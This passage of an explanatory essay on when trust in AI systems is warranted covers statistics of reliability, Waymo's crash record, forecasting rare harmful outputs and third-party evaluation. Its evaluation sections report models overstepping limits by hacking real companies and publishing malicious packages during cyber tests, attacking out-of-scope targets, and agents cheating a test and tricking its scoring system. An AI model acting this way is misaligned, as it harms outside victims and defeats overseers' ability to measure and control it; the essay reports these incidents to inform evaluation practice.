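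They tried this with greatest common divisors, according to an earlier abstract of the paper. Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and offers the equation 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18 as proof. A verifier can check that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must also divide the left side of the equation, and therefore 18, so none can be larger than 18. A model that answered 6 couldn't supply such an equation, because adding or subtracting multiples of 252 and 198 always gives a multiple of 18.

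Harder problems may need an interactive proof, in which the verifier asks a series of partly random questions. It must have two properties:

- Completeness: for every input, some prover can always convince the verifier of the right answer.
- Soundness: for every input and every wrong answer, no prover can convince the verifier with a probability above a small number s.

Soundness is a guarantee about each input separately, which a test score can't provide. It holds for every model, including one that has unlimited computing power and knows how the verifier works. A developer can therefore train a model against the verifier repeatedly without weakening the guarantee, whereas repeated use of a test set makes its score less reliable.

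The model's success rate is still an average. Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if, on inputs from a given distribution, it convinces the verifier with probability at least β. Such a model is right at least β − s of the time. If β is low, Bob will often get no proven answer, but he will rarely accept a wrong one.

How often an accepted answer is wrong depends on s and on the model. Suppose a model gives a right answer and proves it 10% of the time, is wrong the other 90% of the time, and the verifier accepts 1% of its wrong answers. Then only about 92% of the accepted answers are correct. Requiring a second, independent check cuts the 1% to 0.01% and raises the share of accepted answers that are correct to 99.9%.

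This approach needs a precise definition of a right answer and a proof that the verifier is sound. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes the dependence on hand-crafted verifiers and studies trained verifiers. A human checker may make mistakes, a problem that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) addresses. Earlier guarantees from the same researchers assumed an ideal checker.

When Bob trusts a proven answer, he relies on the verifier, which Amit and colleagues call the "anchor of trust", and on whoever proved it sound. This isn't extrinsic trust in the model, because it doesn't depend on the model's record. It isn't intrinsic trust either, because Bob doesn't need to know how the model found the answer. The skin clinic has no such verifier, because nothing in a photograph can prove that a mole is benign. The closest equivalent is a biopsy, which the classifier is supposed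 to spare most patients.

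## Records from deployment and claims that failures are rare

Suppose that after a year of use, the clinic's classifier has assessed 1,000 moles and, as far as anyone knows, has never called a melanoma benign. Jacovi and colleagues regard cases from deployment as the most trustworthy evidence of how a system generally behaves. Grote and colleagues describe a philosophical view called computational reliabilism, on which people are justified in trusting a model if it has a history of correct outputs. Supporters also ask for other safeguards, such as tests under varied conditions and the trust of relevant experts.

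### Zero failures in 1,000 uses

If a system fails with probability p at each use, and the uses are independent, it gets through n uses without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

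If a system has had no failures in 1,000 uses, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 0.3% on its failure rate, so a million uses could still include about 3,000 failures. A single failure in the 1,000 would raise the limit to about 0.47%.

To estimate how often the classifier misses melanomas, the clinic also has to count only the moles that were melanomas. If 20 of the 1,000 moles were melanomas, the classifier had only 20 chances to miss one, and the miss rate could be as high as 14%.

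Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Americans suffer about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. If each mile counts as a separate trial, the distance that a fleet must cover without a death to show that it is at least as safe is

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

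A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death, and after one death it would have to drive even farther to pass the test.

Some software has to be far more reliable than a car. The usual target for an airliner's flight-control system is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*, used Bayesian reasoning to show how little ordinary testing says about such a target. Suppose an assessor begins with no idea of the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the assessor's probability density for λ is $Te^{-\lambda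 T}$, and the chance of surviving another t hours is

$$\int_0^\infty Te^{-\lambda T}e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{T}{T+t}$$

When t equals T, this probability is one half. So a system that has run for 10,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 10,000 without one, and a 0.1% chance of running another 10 million.

One reply is that engineers do have some idea of the failure rate before they test. Suppose that, from the way a program was designed and checked, the assessor is already 90% sure that it contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. If the program does have such a fault, with failure rate λ, the chance of surviving another t hours becomes

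$$\frac{0.9+0.1\,e^{-\lambda(T+t)}}{0.9+0.1\,e^{-\lambda T}}$$

For t = T, this is at least 97% whatever λ is. When t is ten times T, it never falls much below 93%. Prior evidence can therefore replace a lot of testing, but most of the confidence then comes from the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone could justify prior beliefs strong enough for a target of one in a billion. For a neural network, it is hard to see what would justify even the 90%. The supporting evidence would also concern how the program works, so trust based on it would no longer be purely extrinsic.

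### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in five American urban areas. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
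| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. Waymo plots its own intervals as error bars, so the intervals in the table were recalculated and are approximate. They treat the human rates as exactly known. For an earlier and smaller record of 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* reports that injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% rarer than for human drivers, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

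These results don't meet Kalra and Paddock's standard, which concerns deaths. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the distance too short for a significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even zero deaths would fall just short of significance at the 5% level. Injuries are much more common, so the evidence about them is much stronger, but it supports a claim about deaths only if we assume that whatever prevents injuries also prevents deaths.

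Waymo compares its cars with all drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, on the same types of road, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be roughly 75%.

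Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver is too low a bar, because the average includes distracted drivers and old cars. The comparison may therefore mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo can reasonably reply that, in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent models. Emergency braking also mainly prevents rear-end collisions, whereas Waymo's largest reduction is at intersections.

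Another objection is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, with nobody inside to be injured. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. This probably lowers the injury figures a little. But the cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes did.

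The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using data covering about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts involving their driverless cars, so the researchers first had to judge which crashes people would normally have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies were of that kind. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* adds that injury crashes were 81% rarer, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, but that the overall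 crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, so a resident there could not have relied on the overall result.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

Companies' language models answer billions of requests a day, so a failure too rare to appear in any test can still happen often. A model can answer the same question differently each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the risk from each test question's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and not just from whether the model passed or failed. Two tests of 1,000 questions might both produce no harmful answers, even though the riskiest question has an elicitation probability of one in 50 in the first test and one in a billion in the second.

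The forecast works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test question, and convert it into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$, where S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ.
3. Extend the line to the score that one question in n exceeds, by setting S to 1/n. This gives $\psi_n=-(\ln n+b)/a$. (The paper prints the wrong sign before b.)
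4. Convert that score back into a probability, which is the forecast for the riskiest of n questions.

Suppose one question in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The tenfold increase in questions cuts the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, each of the next two tenfold increases also cuts it by a third, so the forecast probability is about 1/460 for 10,000 questions and 1/60 for 100,000. Extreme value theory makes such a line plausible under fairly general conditions, but doesn't guarantee it.

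Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

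Those forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated harmful content. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

A high total risk doesn't require any single risky question. If the questions have elicitation probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one failure is

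$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

A million requests that each carry a one-in-a-million risk have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure.

The method supports a claim that failures are rare better than the rule of three does, because it uses information about near misses. But Jones and colleagues forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. They also drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail. The models in the experiments are old, so a developer would have to check that the straight line holds for a current one.

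### Failures that never enter the record

All these calculations assume that someone notices each failure. The clinic learns that its classifier missed a melanoma only if the patient comes back. If 20 patients received a wrong "benign" in the past year and five have returned so far, the clinic knows of five of the 20 failures. It can wait for more patients to return before counting, but its figures will then cover an earlier period.

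Waymo's record has a similar delay, because Waymo takes the severity of a crash from police reports and marks it as unknown if the report has not arrived by publication. The newest crashes are the most likely to lack a report. The percentages in the March and June 2026 editions both imply three serious crashes, so the 50.7 million miles in between apparently added none. If no serious crashes from those miles are still marked as unknown, the rule of three would put the rate for those miles below 0.06 per million, less than a third of the human rate.

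People can also correct errors before they do harm. If the classifier is wrong about 6% of moles and the clinic's doctors catch four fifths of its mistakes, patients receive a wrong diagnosis 1.2% of the time. That rate accurately describes the doctors and the classifier together, but it will rise fivefold if the clinic lets the classifier work alone. Waymo's cars can signal remote staff for help in unusual situations, so Waymo's record likewise describes cars with that help available.

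In other cases, the system's answer determines whether anyone learns the correct one, which researchers call the selective labels problem. A bank finds out whether the applicants it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the ones it rejected would have done so. The clinic takes a biopsy only when the classifier answers "cancerous". Suppose it gives that answer for 100 of 2,000 moles, and 60 of those turn out to be cancers. The biopsy results don't show how many of the other 1,900 moles are also cancers. If five are, the classifier caught 92% of all cancers, but if 50 are, it caught only 55%.

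A random check can help estimate how many cancers the program missed. If a specialist carefully examines 300 of the 1,900 moles, chosen at random, and finds no cancer, then by the rule of three at most about 1% of all 1,900, or 19 moles, are cancers. The program would then have caught at least 76% of cancers. A bank can run a similar check by accepting a few random applicants it would normally reject, though it loses money when they default.

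### Predictions that change what they predict

An accurate warning can look like a false alarm when people act on it and prevent the harm, so the more harm a program's warnings prevent, the less accurate they appear. Suppose a hospital's program raises 100 sepsis alerts, and 40 of those patients would have developed sepsis without treatment. If prompt treatment prevents it in half of the 40, only 20 develop sepsis, and 20% of the alerts appear correct in the record instead of 40%.

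Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. They let the distribution of cases depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the cases that arise when people use it, the expected error is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

With ordinary expected error, changing the model changes only the loss on each case. Here θ appears twice because changing the model also changes which cases and outcomes occur. A record collected with one model therefore isn't a fair test of another.

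Suppose a bank charges more interest to groups with a high predicted default rate, and this makes repayment harder, so that the real default rate is 4% plus half the predicted rate. If the bank predicts 4%, 6% default. It retrains its program and predicts 6%, but then 7% default. After more rounds, the prediction settles at 8%, where it matches the real rate. Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable, and prove that repeated retraining reaches one if outcomes react weakly enough to predictions. In this example, with squared error as the loss, each percentage point added to the prediction must add less than one percentage point to the real rate.

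At 8% the bank's record looks perfectly calibrated, but the predictions cause half the defaults. To learn what would have happened without the predictions, the bank would need to compare groups that it treated differently, ideally in a randomised trial. Grote and colleagues caution that the methods for finding stable points are proven to work only under stylised conditions.

### Records after an update

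When the company sends a new version of the classifier, the clean record describes a program the clinic no longer uses. The clinic can recover part of the record by running the new version on its stored photographs. If the two versions disagree on 2% of them, their accuracies on those photographs can't differ by more than 2 percentage points, and the clinic needs to check only the cases where they disagree. This works less well for a driverless car or an AI assistant, because a different action early in a task can change the situations that come later.

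Waymo's record combines all versions of its software and hardware. Separating them would leave too few crashes per version for precise comparisons. Figures in the two 2026 editions work out to 0.53 injury crashes per million miles in the newest quarter and 0.71 before that, but chance alone could explain the difference. Before releasing a new version, Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether it is safe enough, and treats the record as a later check on that process. The record is therefore evidence that the approval process works, and it supports trust in a new version only if Waymo keeps using the same process.

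### Monitoring for a rise in errors

The clinic will want to keep checking, because its patients may change as well as its software. A standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate is unsuitable for this, because running it on each week's cases would give a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing had changed.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use limits that remain valid however often someone looks. Let U be an upper limit on the error rate from the original test, $\epsilon$ the increase that the user tolerates, and $L_t$ a lower limit on the error rate in use, calculated from the first t cases. The user raises an alarm as soon as

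$$L_t > U+\epsilon$$

One way to calculate such limits is to imagine betting on mistakes. The company's test puts the classifier's error rate at no more than about 7%, and the clinic tolerates an increase of 3 points, so the limit to test is m = 10%. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the program is wrong about case i and 0 if it is right. A gambler who starts with one dollar has, after t cases,

$$W_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1+\lambda(Z_i-m)\big)$$

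With λ = 10/9, each mistake doubles the money and each right answer reduces it by a ninth. The game is fair at an error rate of exactly 10%, and at a lower rate the gambler tends to lose. A game that isn't in the gambler's favour has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, no matter how long it lasts. The clinic can therefore check after every patient and raise an alarm at 20 dollars. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, plus the small chance that the 7% was too low. If the error rate is 20% from the start, the alarm comes after an average of about 75 cases.

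This simple version is slow to detect a rise in errors after a long good period. After 1,000 cases at a 6% error rate, the gambler has almost nothing left, and a later rise to 20% would typically take more than 1,500 cases to detect. The clinic would do better to restart the game regularly and divide the 5% among the restarts. It also needs the correct diagnosis for each case it counts, so late diagnoses delay the alarm.

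### Combining many cheap checks with a few expert ones

Correct answers from experts are expensive, while another program can grade every case cheaply but not always correctly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, combine the two. Suppose the clinic's AI assistant has written N summaries of patient records, and a grading program g marks each as bad (1) or good (0). Doctors give the correct verdict Y on a separate random sample of n summaries. The estimated share of bad summaries is

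$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde X_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i-g(X_i)\big)$$

The first term is the grader's verdict on all N summaries, and the second corrects it by the grader's average error in the sample. In expectation, the grader's verdicts cancel out and only the average of Y remains, so even a bad grader doesn't bias the estimate. The 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_g^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{Y-g}^2}{n}}$$

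where the two variances are those of the grader's verdicts and of its errors. For example, the grader might mark 22% of 100,000 summaries as bad. Doctors check 500 others and disagree with it on 25 of them: it wrongly marked 15 as bad and missed 10 that were bad. The correction is −5/500, or −1 point, so the estimate is 21%, with a margin of 2.0 points. If the doctors found 100 bad summaries among the 500, their verdicts alone would give 20% with a margin of 3.5 points, and they would need to check about 1,600 summaries to match the combined precision.

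The doctors have to choose their sample at random. If they check only summaries that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong for the rest. The grader must also make fewer errors than the assistant. If one summary in 1,000 is bad and the grader is wrong about one in 100, the grader's errors add more uncertainty than its verdicts remove, so the clinic would get a more precise estimate from the doctors alone.

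## Trusting the evaluation of a third party

Most clinics that buy the classifier will not test it themselves but will rely on someone who has, such as a university laboratory that reported 94% accuracy. Jacovi and colleagues call this gaining extrinsic trust by proxy. Even if an expert at the laboratory works out how the classifier reasons and approves of that reasoning, a clinic that takes her word for it has only extrinsic trust, because it understands the classifier no better than before.

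The expert, whom Jacovi and colleagues compare to a teacher assessing pupils, need not share the clinic's risk. If the classifier misses a melanoma, the patient suffers and the clinic may face a lawsuit, while the laboratory has already collected its fee. The clinic therefore also has to decide whether it can trust the people at the laboratory.

Held-out data can't establish whether the laboratory is trustworthy. The clinic could in principle count how many of the laboratory's past reports turned out to be right, as it would for a classifier's outputs, but evaluators write few reports and hardly anyone checks them. Even if ten reports out of ten held up, the laboratory's error rate could be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for a system with no recorded failures. A laboratory that was honest about ten small customers may also behave differently when a large one threatens to leave.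 Unlike a classifier, however, an evaluator can make a promise and accept liability for breaking it.

The causal definition of warranted trust suggests what the clinic should ask. Its trust in the report is warranted if a worse program would have led to a worse report. That can fail in at least five ways:

- The evaluator isn't competent enough to notice the fault.
- The evaluator depends on the developer and has a reason to overlook it.
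- The evaluator tests a different system from the one customers get.
- The developer has the test cases, so a worse program can score just as well.
- The evaluator finds the fault but isn't free to publish it.

### Who pays and who holds the answers

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI said that its model o3 had solved over 25% of them. No other model had solved much more than 2%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, published the same day, acknowledged OpenAI's support. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on LessWrong, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

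Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

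An Epoch representative said in reply to the LessWrong post that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for it without testing the model on the held-out set.

None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But as several commenters pointed out, a company that promises not to train on them can still score one experimental model after another and keep whatever scores well, which is adaptive reuse. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had done either. Many people had trusted the benchmark because they thought no AI company had the answers. Their trust was unwarranted even if the score was honest, because they would have trusted the benchmark just as much if OpenAI had misused the answers.

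Epoch now discloses the arrangement alongside its results and reports separate scores for problems whose solutions OpenAI has and for held-out problems, whose solutions it doesn't have. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 42% of the held-out problems in the main set and 52% of the others. On the hardest tier, it solved 55% of the held-out problems and 25% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The main set has only 53 held-out problems, so the margin of error for the 10-point gap is about 15 points under a normal approximation. This check would therefore catch flagrant misuse but could easily miss a modest advantage.

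OpenAI's funding seems to be the smallest problem here. Such questions are expensive to write, and Epoch says it approached several potential funders. Withholding more of the solutions from OpenAI and disclosing its sponsorship to everyone at the start would have prevented most of the damage, even with the same funder.

### Whether the evaluator can run the test

An evaluator's independence is of little use if nobody catches its mistakes. Several AI companies hire Irregular, a security firm, to test whether their models can break into computers. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the model has to find a secret hidden on another machine in a fictional network.

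Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what went wrong in some of these exercises. Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one exercise, Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website. In four runs, Claude failed to reach the fictional target, found the real company and broke into its systems. In another exercise, Claude published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers.

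Neither company noticed the incidents for months. The earliest date from April, and Anthropic found them in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The two victims that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed either.

Other companies had similar problems. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked an outside organisation, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). This happened during a test in which Irregular had not blocked internet access. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May (Willison, 2026).

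Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes a security expert who says that preventing internet access in such tests is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular replied that the incidents involved no escape from a secure environment and that no issues remained open. According to Semafor's source, Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

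Only six of the runs Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in, so they can hardly have changed Claude's average scores. Someone who relies on such a report has more reason to worry that the developer and the evaluator were both wrong about the test conditions. If a model can search the internet when everyone thinks it can't, its score may measure how well it finds answers online.

When several companies use the same evaluator, their evaluations are also more likely to miss the same fault. Suppose an evaluator has a 10% chance of overlooking a certain fault. If four companies each hire a different evaluator, and the evaluators' mistakes are independent, the chance that all four overlook it is one in 10,000. If all four companies hire the same evaluator, and it works the same way each time, the chance is one in ten. Four favourable reports from one firm are therefore much weaker evidence than four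 from different firms.

### What the evaluator can examine

An evaluator may also test a different system from the one customers use. When Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored about 10% on FrontierMath. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's earlier score of over 25% probably came from a version with more computing power, and OpenAI had also published a lower-bound score in December. Both companies' scores could be correct, but only Epoch's described the version customers could use.

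Sometimes an evaluator needs more access than a customer has. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures help to show what could happen if the safeguards failed. They don't measure how often the released product would do the same for an ordinary customer with the safeguards on, so an evaluator needs to test that version too.

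The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a company can control even when it invites outsiders to investigate. OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had developed a universal way to cheat on the test they were taking, and then spent days trying to trick its scoring system. These findings reflect badly on OpenAI, so the investigation was more than a public relations exercise.

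OpenAI set the period under investigation as 7 to 13 July. Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the report's opening. Reader comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* quote further limits from the full report. The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either. Because they had so little time, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 to read the agents' transcripts, although a GPT-5.6 model had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, the GPT-5.6 agent doing the analysis did not make clear that another agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

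OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice when the data proved inadequate. METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Transcripts alone rarely reveal why a model behaved as it did. With this access, an investigator might find the cause by changing one condition at a time and checking whether the behaviour recurred.

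### Who decides what gets published

OpenAI could also redact the report on the Hugging Face attack. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted, but readers have to trust METR on this. Some LessWrong commenters argue that the report wasn't independent at all, because METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill for future access.

A similar condition applied to an earlier METR report, on the risk that AI agents might intentionally cause harm inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine internal models and private evidence, but Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* indicates that each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared. Companies have legitimate secrets and might have refused to take part without this condition, but it leaves readers unable to tell whether any evidence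 left out contained trade secrets or showed a failure.

Suppressing bad results is most harmful when a developer can also choose its evaluator. Suppose 20 of 100 mole-classification programs are faulty, and an evaluator passes every sound program and catches 90% of the faulty ones. If it publishes every result, two faulty programs pass, and they make up 2.4% of the programs that pass. Now suppose a developer can hide a failed evaluation and try up to three more evaluators, whose mistakes are independent. About seven faulty programs will eventually pass, and their share rises to 7.9%, even though every evaluator is honest and as competent as the first. The clinic should therefore ask the company whether anyone else has tested the program.

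### What companies have promised and what the law requires

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let third-party evaluators work inside them. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to doing so and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could have far better access than visitors who stay for six days. But they may find it harder to criticise people they work with every day, so the value of the pledge will depend on who pays the evaluators and what they may publish.

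On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that includes an external auditor and internal controls. NDTV Profit describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord would give nobody the power to stop a signatory from dismissing its auditor after a bad report.

Some lawmakers have tried to regulate auditors. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that people be able to report auditors' misconduct to it. These measures address auditors' competence and independence, but they don't require developers to hire an auditor.

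The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. It can do so to investigate systemic risks, or when a developer's documents aren't enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse. But the Commission isn't required to evaluate models, so one on the European market may not have been evaluated this way. The power to evaluate also wouldn't cover the clinic's classifier, which does only one task.

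### Whether outside evaluation should be compulsory

The main argument for making evaluation compulsory is that voluntary evaluation lets the company choose the evaluator, set the scope and withdraw access. A company that agrees to a thorough evaluation also risks bad publicity that a more secretive competitor avoids. One LessWrong commenter suggests following the model of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes without needing the airline's permission. Compulsion would most improve evaluators' independence and freedom to publish, because an evaluator with a legal right to return has less reason to please the company.

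Cost is a serious objection to third-party evaluation. The comments on the Hugging Face report cite METR's estimate that analysing about a week of the agents' activity used some $400,000 of computing at OpenAI's usual prices, plus the investigators' time. OpenAI can afford that, but a small company that makes mole classifiers may not. One evaluation also can't easily serve for every use. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue for developers and auditors, points out that a system that analyses job applications needs different criteria from one that inspects car bodies. Lawmakers could limit the cost by requiring outside evaluation only where failures would do great harm.

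Companies can also influence compulsory audits. American law required Enron to have its accounts audited, but its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from it as a consultant, and the audits did not expose the fraud. The same could easily happen in AI evaluation, because it has few qualified firms and a handful of very large customers. It would help if a regulator assigned the evaluators and paid them from a levy on developers, although the regulator itself might still come to depend on the industry for expertise.

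The objection that certificates give false assurance is the hardest to answer. Suppose a clinic's own test would catch 95% of inadequate programs, while an official evaluation catches 70%. If the clinic sees the official certificate and skips its own test, its chance of accepting an inadequate program rises from 5% to 30%. Requiring programs to pass both would cut that chance to 1.5% if the two tests' errors were independent. A certificate is less likely to mislead if it states which version was tested, what kinds of cases were used, and what the evaluator was not allowed to examine, because the clinic then knows what it still has to check.

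## Whether users' trust follows measured performance

An accurate evaluation of the classifier does little good if the clinic's doctors ignore the results. One doctor may follow the classifier because she likes new technology, and another may reject it because he dislikes computers. Neither attitude depends on how well the classifier performs, so both are unwarranted.

Jacovi and colleagues turn their causal definition of warranted trust into an experiment:

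1. Measure how much users trust the model.
2. Change the model's real trustworthiness, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions, or replacing it with an oracle that is always right.
3. Measure trust again. The more it has changed, the more of it was warranted.

Suppose 100 doctors use the classifier on stored photographs and learn the diagnosis after each one. When a doctor's own answer differs from the classifier's, she switches to the classifier's answer 70% of the time on average. The researchers then secretly give half of the doctors a version that is only 75% accurate. After another 100 photographs, the doctors with the original classifier switch 74% of the time and the others 45%. Trust in the original classifier changes through practice alone, so the lower accuracy of the replacement accounts for the 29-point gap between the groups.

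This experiment can't show whether the doctors trust the program the right amount, since 45% may still be too high for the weakened version. It also can't show why their trust changes. If the weakened version is slower, they may trust it less for that reason, and would go on trusting a program that got worse but stayed fast. If their trust doesn't change, that doesn't prove they are careless. When accuracy falls from 94% to 90%, the expected number of mistakes in 50 photographs rises from three to five, and nobody could reliably notice that difference.

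A doctor whose extrinsic trust rests on the company's report will trust the secretly weakened program as much as before, because the score in the report is still 94%. Her trust may still be warranted, because a new evaluation would have produced a lower score and she would have responded to it. To test extrinsic trust, the researchers have to evaluate the weakened program again and show her the new score.

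### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, varied both a model's stated score and the performance people saw. In the first of three experiments, 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at 40 speed-dating events would want to see their date again. For each event, each worker made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

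The researchers told some participants that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on held-out data, and gave others no accuracy figure. Everyone saw the same 40 predictions from the model. After the first 20, a screen showed participants their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%.

When participants first disagreed with the model, those told it scored 90% or 95% switched to its answer more often than those told 60%, 70% or nothing. The stated score explained 6.1% of the variation in switching before the feedback screen, but only 1.4% after it.

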